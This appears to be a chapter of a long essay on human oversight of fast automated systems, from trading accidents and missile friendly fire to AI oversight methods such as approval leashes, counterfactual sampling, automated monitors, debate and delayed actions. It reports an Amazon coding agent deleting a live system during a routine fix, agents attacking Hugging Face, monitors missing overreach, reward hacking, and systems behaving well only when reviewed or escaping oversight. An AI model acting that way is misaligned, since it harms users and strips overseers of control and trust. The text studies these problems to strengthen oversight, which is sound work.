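| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders | Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading |
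| During the same period | Sent even more wrong orders | Technicians removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too |
| About 10:15 | Stopped sending the orders | Began dealing with billions of dollars in unwanted shares |

Knight's staff noticed the problem almost at once but didn't understand it. The account where the positions appeared also held positions from other sources, and the monitoring screen lagged under heavy trading and didn't show the limits. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system. Staff received warning e-mails 89 minutes before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

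Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If the system had run at a tenth of the speed and people had taken just as long to stop it, Knight might have lost about $46 million, which it could probably have survived. But the lower speed would also have delayed every legitimate order, and an automatic stop would have worked better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could halt trading. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, so at a steady rate they would have passed $2 million in under a second.

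Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013). The rule already applied to Knight on the day of the accident. When Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly confirmed that existing ones worked and didn't consider what would happen if this system malfunctioned.

### Price changes within a second

Much smaller crashes happen too fast for anyone to see. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for moves of at least 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds, in which the price changed at least ten times in the same direction. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day.

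Johnson's group also found that the pattern changed at the shortest durations. An earlier version of the work, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), puts the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for upward spikes, and interprets it as a switch from trading by people and machines to trading by machines alone. For comparison, the group cited an estimate that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in trouble.

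Johnson's group proposed an explanation based on crowding. Programs with very little time can process little information, so they have only a few simple strategies to choose from. When there are more programs than strategies, many of them do the same thing at once and push the price sharply one way. Copies of one language model might instead crowd together because they share the same training.

Later evidence casts doubt on this explanation. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of such events. One large, careless order can exhaust the available offers without any feedback between programs. Prices were almost back to normal after one trade in a quarter of the cases, but they recovered completely within 100 trades in fewer than 40%.

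Either way, people can't intervene in these events as they happen. Markets have survived thousands of them, probably because most briefly affect one company's shares and involve modest sums. This is good evidence that people can let a fast machine run without intervening when each failure is small, as the bound on losses for narrow components predicts. It provides little evidence about machines whose failures can be large.

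### Trading halts and price bands

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set level. Sandberg points out that its value depends on which quantity is measured. The breaker will cause false alarms if the quantity can cross that level when there is no danger, and it will miss real trouble if danger can arise without the crossing. He also warns that a breaker stops only the events its designers described and may give people false confidence about the rest.

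Knight's accident is a clear example of checking the wrong quantity. The firm's control rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but most of the faulty orders had reasonable prices. The problem was that there were far too many of them. Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks involved, so a circuit breaker set at 10% would have left most of them trading. Comparing the number of shares sent out with the number that customers had ordered would have caught the fault at once.

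After the flash crash, US regulators adopted three protections:

- **Pauses for single shares.** From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes.
- **Price bands.** These replaced the single-share pauses from 2013. Shares can't trade outside a moving range, usually 5% either side of the recent average price for large companies. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.
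- **Market-wide halts.** Falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 now stop all share trading for 15 minutes (before 3:25 p.m.), and a fall of 20% ends the day's trading.

A band has an advantage over a halt because it blocks the bad trade, so no human or machine has to respond in time. But a 5% band would let through most of the events Johnson's group counted, since many were much smaller than that.

Evidence from later crises is mixed. The market-wide halt stopped US trading on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges concluded that it had worked as intended. But on 24 August 2015, price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so pauses in some shares and funds made it harder for traders to value others.

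In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the market reached the next threshold and they could no longer sell. Regulators suspended the system that night. An AI agent could have a similar incentive to rush if it learned that a limit was about to stop its work, though trading halts are no direct evidence that it would do so.

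A halt can also push activity elsewhere. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange switched some shares from automatic to slower, partly manual trading, but other exchanges kept trading them at full speed. According to CME Group, Accenture fell to one cent less than two minutes after New York slowed its trading. CME had an interest in making its own trading pause look better by comparison, and Schapiro reported disagreement over whether New York's slowdown had driven buyers away or attracted them. The later rules apply across US stock exchanges, which removes most of this problem. A speed cap on AI in only one country would have the same problem, since activity could move to other countries.

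Exchanges have also started measuring how fast prices move. CME Group's Velocity Logic can pause trading when a price moves by a preset amount within a preset time. It detects sudden drops that a limit on the whole day's fall would miss, but not slower declines of the same size.

### The IEX delay and batch auctions

Trading halts respond to trouble after it begins, while two other reforms aim to make extreme speed less profitable. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so each firm has a reason to keep getting faster even when the added speed does little for society.

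IEX, a US stock exchange that the SEC approved in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. When prices change elsewhere, IEX uses this time to update certain customers' orders, so that faster traders can't exploit the outdated prices. The delay is too short to help anyone supervise the market, because a person takes roughly 250 milliseconds to react to a simple signal, about 700 times as long.

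Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, found in a 2018 study that trading costs improved somewhat after IEX became an exchange, which is evidence against fears that a delay would disrupt the wider market. Canada's Alpha exchange had worse results with a delay of a few milliseconds that some traders could avoid. Haoming Chen and colleagues (2017) found that this design helped those traders at the expense of others. The effects of a delay therefore depend heavily on who can avoid it.

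Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) proposed a larger change. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. Under their proposal, an exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. Traders would compete mainly on price, and speed would matter only for news that arrived just before the auction:

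share of time in which speed matters = speed advantage ÷ time between auctions

With an auction every 100 milliseconds, being one millisecond faster would help only 1% of the time. Doubling the interval would halve this again.

The proposal is based on evidence that the speed race doesn't end by itself. Budish's group studied brief price differences between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a New York fund that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, competition cut the time these differences typically lasted from 97 to 7 milliseconds, but the profit on each stayed about the same. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) examined records from the London Stock Exchange and found that such races made up about 20% of trading volume. They estimated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

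This is stronger evidence for the problem than for the proposed solution, because few exchanges have tried frequent auctions as their main system. Such auctions are at least practical on a large scale, since Taiwan's stock exchange ran them every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

Neither reform alone would keep a person in control, but batching at longer intervals could. If the kettle shop paid refunds once an hour, a faster language model would have little advantage, and a clerk could see all 3,000 refunds, their total and any unusual pattern before the shop sent the money.

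### Patriot's friendly-fire cases in 2003

Air defence gives people even less time to act than many business decisions do. A missile flying low over the sea at 700 metres per second might first appear on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away, leaving about 36 seconds before impact. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can therefore detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once a crew has switched it on. The Patriot, a ground-based missile system, has a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must order each launch (a human in the loop) and an automatic mode in which it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop).

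During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the plane as a missile attacking its radar. The classification criteria were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited the information it could get from other units.

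The Patriot's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry noted that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. It concluded that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as the aircraft's path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if a real missile had been coming.

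On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, near Karbala. American investigators found that the system had mistaken his F/A-18 for an enemy missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the former US defence official Paul Scharre writes that a commander had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

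The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same campaign, or more than 4,500 for each missile. If the Patriot had mistaken even one friendly mission in 4,500 for a threat, it would have had as many wrong targets as real ones. It actually shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 missions, but those shootdowns still killed three people.

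The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited an attack by many missiles, but not skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control over major actions, and better identification and communications. Operators also tended to trust the machine, a tendency known as automation bias, so a return to manual approval alone could not have solved the problem. The crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to trust the system and might well have approved the same mistake.

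### Accounts of twenty-second target approvals

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that the army had approved its use after a check found an error rate of about 10%. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

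The Israeli army disputed the report, telling *The Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently, but didn't say how long these examinations took. No independent investigator has published an audit of the system, so the 20-second figure rests on anonymous testimony.

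If the account is accurate, the machine's speed did not force the checks to be short. A name on a list can usually wait, unlike an incoming missile, which has to be dealt with in seconds. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking each for an hour would take about 18 people working full-time for a year. That is a lot of work, but an army could do it if it were willing to approve targets more slowly. A speed cap on the software would have changed little once the list existed, as long as the commanders still wanted so many targets.

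Sandberg describes the pressure behind such choices. As drone systems become faster, the pilot becomes the slowest part and gets blamed for poor performance, although responsible moral judgement takes time. He also notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington but 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi, which leaves very little time to find out whether a launch was accidental.

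### What carries over to general components

The accidents suggest lessons for AI agents. Staff need permission to disconnect a system before they understand its fault. Knight's technicians lacked clear guidance on this. A limit must be able to stop the machine, not just appear in a policy. People should also check that a change of mode won't remove the last decision left to them, as one apparently did at Karbala. These lessons apply to both narrow and general components.

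Markets' methods of recovering from mistakes are harder to apply to AI systems. Exchanges can cancel trades, although usually only those at clearly wrong prices. After Knight's accident, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Exchanges also close at night and at weekends, which gives people time to investigate, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July 2026. A company could give its agents closing hours and hold their payments overnight, but it can't impose these limits on an outside attacker or on a customer who has copied leaked data.

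Trading programs are also mostly narrow. Knight's system could only send orders, so the worst it could do was lose a very large amount of money. Some trading programs interpret text, which makes them easier to mislead. Sandberg recounts how oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur war of 1973, which traders' systems apparently took for current news. Those programs could only trade on their mistake, whereas a general agent that misunderstood a message might send e-mails, change files or write new software.

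Measurement is the hardest part of market controls to copy for AI. An exchange records every price and order, and a broker can count its positions, but no comparable number shows whether an AI agent is pursuing the wrong goal. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They concluded that public information alone can't reveal such an escape in real time or with high confidence, partly because the most useful records belong to private companies.

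The experts had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the companies that run large models. Such monitoring could show that an unexpected agent is working, much as trading volume shows activity in a market, but not whether its work is harmful. The most reliable signs in an agent's behaviour, such as doing far more than its task needs or using sophisticated methods for a trivial goal, require interpretation. Bollinger and colleagues rated activity at an inhuman pace a poor sign because it is easy to imitate.

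They also describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. A breaker that counted actions per second might never have tripped, because a single deletion can cause an outage.

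## Overseeing systems too fast to follow

To stop a single harmful action, like the deletion at Amazon, somebody has to judge the action itself. People can't judge every action of a fast system, but they may be able to judge a few well-chosen ones while the rest go ahead at full speed. The four main ways to do this are requiring approval only for consequential decisions, having the system predict what a reviewer would say, having an automated monitor pass difficult cases to people, and delaying irreversible actions.

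Suppose a company's agents make ten million decisions a day, and 200 of them are serious enough that the company wants a person to consider them. Reviewing every decision for ten seconds would take about 3,500 people working eight hours a day.

### Approval only for consequential decisions

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a "leash" for very capable AI: a system must get a person's approval before any consequential action, and the person has to do more than click "OK". He expected that even AI that did what its makers intended would push people out of decisions, because companies run by AI would work much faster than those run by people.

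The leash needs a definition of "consequential" and a person with the authority to refuse. It works like this:

1. The model recognises that its next action is consequential and stops.
2. It explains the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, and teaches the person any background she lacks.
3. If necessary, it gives her a quiz to check that she has understood.
4. She approves or refuses, and the model obeys.

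Each lesson and quiz leads to an informed decision about one action. If both together took 20 minutes, the company's 200 serious decisions a day would take 67 hours, or the work of about eight people.

The quiz would make it hard to approve actions out of habit. Someone who guessed at five questions with four options each would get them all right about one time in a thousand. But the quiz tests only whether the overseer learned what the model taught her, so she could get full marks after a misleading lesson.

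Researchers have studied a similar arrangement called consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer and responds to a person's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in this position. It cites an earlier experiment in which many people judged wrongly because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Consultancy didn't make them more accurate, with about 51% choosing correctly beforehand and 49% afterwards.

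The advisers in that experiment had instructions to defend the false statement half the time, so an honest adviser would probably help more. The leash therefore depends heavily on the model's honesty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that people accept a model's answer only if it passes checks that rarely let a false claim through. For the leash, this could mean somebody else writes the quiz, or the person compares the model's figures with the company's own records.

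Schulman called his idea deeply flawed. He expected strong pressure to remove the leash because it slows things down, and many programmers have since turned off much simpler permission prompts. He worried even more that regulators would use such a rule to stop AI from doing work it should be allowed to do. New York's subway trains still have conductors, he said, because their union lobbied for them. But he thought developers could start on a simple version immediately. An assistant that asks before it spends money or gives a password to another website would already help against phishing.

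### What counts as consequential

Schulman's examples of consequential actions were a large enough transaction and a decision to fire someone. A limit based on money would miss many others. For example, an e-mail admitting fault for a kettle fire costs nothing to send but could decide a lawsuit. *Metis AI* (2026) suggests a broader test: whether an action has legal, financial, reputational or institutional consequences that spread among people and cannot be undone.

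People disagree about which actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools used by AI agents into five classes of reversibility. They could compare 481 of these ratings with ones based on the tools' own safety labels, and 118 differed. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI model's help, agreed with 75 and chose a more cautious class for 67. Some of the disagreements were about whether an action still counts as reversible once an outsider has seen the result, and who has to be able to reverse it.

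A cautious definition also produces many approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 test tasks that involved no attack. Their software would have requested approval for 1,904 of 8,761 actions, more than one in five. At that rate, the company with ten million decisions a day would need over two million approvals daily. Reversibility is therefore too broad a test by itself, and the company would also have to consider how much harm an action could do.

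Even a small action can matter if it comes early. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an irreversible step near the start of a task can restrict every later correction. If an agent reorganising a company's suppliers cancels a contract that is hard to replace in its second step, a manager who reviews the final plan may have no good options left.

The definition largely determines how many people the leash requires. If the definition covered 2,000 decisions a day instead of 200, the company would need about 83 people to approve them, and those people would probably feel pressure to shorten the lessons.

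### Counterfactual oversight

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way for people to influence every decision while reviewing almost none of them. In counterfactual oversight, a system acts on its prediction of what a human reviewer would say, and people review a small random sample of cases. It needs a model that can predict people's judgements, a source of randomness and some reviewers:

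1. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it tosses a heavily biased coin, which might come up heads 0.001% of the time.
2. However the coin lands, the system predicts what a reviewer would say if it came up heads, and acts on that prediction.
3. If the coin did come up heads, a person reviews the case, possibly long afterwards.
4. The predictor learns from the person's answer.

At this rate, ten million decisions a day produce 100 real reviews (10,000,000 × 0.00001). If each review took an hour, the company would need about 13 reviewers. The system would never have to wait for them, so they could consult colleagues or look up records. Christiano suggested that a whole democracy could act as the reviewer.

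The predictor has to estimate correctly what a person would conclude if she reviewed a case, even a case unlike any she has seen. Christiano thought it could learn from other evidence as well as from reviews. For example, someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can infer that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them. The predictor never has to judge better than a person, so he expected good enough predictors to exist by the time AI reached broadly human level.

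The system must not be able to tell which cases people will review. If it could, it might behave well in those cases and differently in the rest, and reviewers would learn nothing about its usual behaviour. Christiano later described a version that selects cases only after the system has made its decision. As long as the system cannot predict the selection, the reviewed cases are a fair sample of all cases.

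A fair sample is good at measuring common errors but poor at catching rare ones:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions per day | Average time until a person reviews one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 27 years |

In every row, the system makes an average of 100,000 wrong decisions for each one that a person reviews. If the company used half of its reviews for the 200 serious decisions, it could check a quarter of them, but still too late to prevent the harm. Protection against a single disastrous decision therefore depends almost entirely on the predictor.

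Christiano argued that if the predictor is strong, any failure must come either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake a human overseer would also have made. This assumes that the system acts on its predictions. He acknowledged that a flexible system that wanted to escape human oversight would have many opportunities to do so, as it would under other kinds of oversight. Its developers would have to make this impossible or, more likely, ensure that the system had no motive to do it. He thought counterfactual oversight might help a little, because people could feasibly oversee a system's plans in fine detail, including any steps to escape their oversight.

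### Monitors that pass selected cases to people

An automated monitor checks an agent's actions against a set of rules and refers some cases to a person. Monitors differ mainly in whether they check an action before or after it happens.

Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code reviews actions before the agent takes them. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, simple rules let clearly safe actions through, and a language model reviews the rest. The model first makes a quick decision, and reasons carefully only if that decision is to block the action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

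The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on Anthropic employees' real work. The second step cut this to 0.4%, but the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic has since improved the monitor with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, cutting its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

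Even a low rate of false alarms produces a lot of work when real danger is rare. If 100 of every million actions were dangerous, a monitor with the March error rates would block 83 of them, along with about 4,000 harmless ones. Only one block in 50 would be justified. The company with ten million decisions a day would need about 170 reviewers if each false alarm took two minutes to check. Letting the agent try another route first avoids most of this work, but people then never see most of the blocked actions.

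OpenAI has used a slower kind of monitor for its internal coding agents. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and examines the agents' actions and reasoning. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious cases to people. These reviews can reveal patterns of bad behaviour, but they would come too late to stop a ten-minute break-in.

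### Can a weaker overseer judge a stronger model?

A monitor and the people it reports to may need to judge a model more capable than they are. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Leong's proposal to slow very capable AI also depends on solving it.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one model tried to defeat another's oversight. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher can expect to win about 10 of every 11 games. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability if developers could use a chain of models, each checking a slightly stronger one.

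| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the hidden liar | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The estimates fell further for stronger systems. Every check in the chain has to succeed, and five checks that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed only 59% of the time. The estimates come from simplified games and older models, so they are better evidence that oversight's success depends on the task than of how often real oversight would fail.

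Debate is the most studied method. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker model or a person decides between them. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so a person could read a whole debate in about two and a half minutes.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41% | 58% |
| Group of people with a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
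| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

People improved considerably, but 58% is still a poor score for approving anything important, since guessing would have been right half the time. The test was hard because it used topics that people often get wrong. Most of the weaker AI judges got no comparable benefit from debate, although the fall in Claude Sonnet 4's score could be due to chance.

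In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) identified conditions that may explain such mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, criticism raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so one independent critique may be enough.

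Critics can also improve training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. But the researchers had to limit each critique to 150 words, because longer ones persuaded the judge whether or not they were right.

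Cooperation between AI advisers may suit the weakest judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of arguing to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with a debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

Nearly all of these experiments tested judgments on a single question, usually one with a known answer. But agents take long series of actions, and often nobody can tell immediately whether a step was right. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it is too early to rank the methods for agents in real use. The results do suggest that giving the person an independent critique along with the model's explanation could improve the leash.

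### Delay before commitment

An agent can also plan at full speed and carry out reversible steps immediately, while its irreversible actions wait for a fixed period. This requires a list of irreversible actions, software that delays them and somebody who can cancel them. When the agent requests such an action, the software records what the action would do, alerts that person and starts a timer. If nobody cancels the action before the timer runs out, it goes ahead.

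Some designs do the opposite and reject an action if nobody responds. In *Right to History* (2026), a held action needs a person's approval, and a timeout counts as a refusal. If the person approves, the system checks the agent's permissions again, because they may have changed during the wait. Refusing by default prevents a tired or absent overseer from letting everything through. It also stops the work when nobody responds, which gives the company a reason to hire enough people.

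Some holds can work without a person. In *MemTX* (2026), an agent can't make an irreversible call while the beliefs behind it are still provisional. A refund, for example, stays blocked until the agent has settled whether the customer is eligible. This may prevent hasty mistakes, but it won't help if the agent is confident and wrong.

Deciding which actions to hold raises the problem of defining "consequential" again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) puts some actions between reversible and irreversible because people can partly make up for them, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken e-mail or cancelling a ticket for a fee. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action's consequences are to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should need beforehand.

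*Parallax* (2026) recommends saving a copy before each change, which lets more actions go ahead without a hold. But when Waghmare and Sufi tested file recovery, restoring the copy also erased edits somebody made after the agent's change. A copy also can't undo the disclosure of a secret, so in that case a hold is useful only before the information leaves the company.

The hold has to be longer than the overseer's response time. Its length also determines how many actions are waiting at any moment:

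actions waiting = actions per hour × hours of hold

If the company held each of its 200 serious decisions a day for four hours, about 33 would be waiting at a time. Checking each for five minutes would take about 17 staff hours a day. If its agents became ten times as fast and made ten times as many such decisions, about 333 would be waiting. People would still have four hours to stop any one of them, however fast the agents ran, but they would have ten times as many to check.

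Holds also add up. If each lasts four hours, a plan with six irreversible steps, each dependent on the one before, would take at least 24 hours. If the agent could submit all six together, they would wait only four hours, and the reviewer could see the whole plan. Information can also go out of date during a hold, so the system should check prices and account balances again before it acts.

### Comparison with a run-speed cap

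| Method | Cost in the example | What it assumes about the AI | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leash | 67 staff hours a day | It recognises serious decisions, stops by itself and explains them honestly | Decides each serious case |
| Counterfactual oversight | 100 staff hours a day, with almost no waiting | It acts on its best prediction and can't tell which cases people will review | Sets the standard by reviewing a sample |
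| Automated monitor | Computing for each check, plus staff for the cases it passes on | The agent may be dishonest, but the monitor must be reliable | Sets the rules and decides a few cases |
| Delay before commitment | 17 staff hours a day and a four-hour wait for serious actions | Little, if separate software holds the actions and describes them accurately | Can stop each serious action |
| Run-speed cap | Slower planning, or more copies | Little, if hardware enforces it, but people need plans they can read and trust | Decides only if somebody is watching |

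A speed cap by itself wouldn't make the company's decisions reviewable. At a tenth of the speed, its agents might make a million decisions a day instead of ten million, and reviewing each one for ten seconds would still take about 350 people. The company could also offset the reduction by running more copies. But a cap can still serve as a backup, because it doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous actions or predict a reviewer's judgement.

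The leash relies most on the model's honesty because the model enforces it on itself. The company could reduce this reliance by having its payment and personnel software refuse serious requests that lack a person's approval, but the model's explanation could still mislead that person. A common standard for controllable AI, described in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), requires a system to follow its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. A system that gave its overseer a one-sided explanation and then obeyed her would fail the second requirement.

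### Real control or control in name

One view is that people can keep real control without deciding individual cases. Ghanem calls approving each action at machine speed "theatre". He assigns people three jobs that machines can't take over: deciding what the system should do, answering for the results and stopping it when its own checks can't be trusted. Boards already control companies in much this way. On this view, 100 careful reviews a day give people more influence than millions of careless approvals, especially if the predictor uses those judgements to shape every other decision.

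The opposing view is that such arrangements gradually turn human control into a formality. In counterfactual oversight, nearly every judgement is a machine's guess at what a person would decide. A monitor selects which cases people see, and under the leash the AI explains the decision to the person meant to check it. Even if every part works as designed, the people in charge may learn only what the system shows them. They also lose practice as they decide fewer cases themselves, so the standard they set may get worse without anyone noticing.

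The disagreement is largely about whether people can discover the system's errors from evidence it doesn't control, and in time to change the outcome. Random reviews meet both conditions for frequent, small errors, as long as the reviewers look at original records. The company can measure the errors, correct the predictor and absorb the losses in the meantime, so people have real control, although they exercise it through policy.

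Random review isn't enough to guard against a single irreversible mistake, because it would almost certainly miss the mistake and would come too late anyway. A person has to be able to refuse the particular action. Holding the action until she approves it gives her this power, and an independent critique makes her more likely to use it well. Planted errors could test this arrangement too, if they included harmful proposals with persuasive but false explanations. If people passed the quiz but still approved these proposals, they would have little real control.
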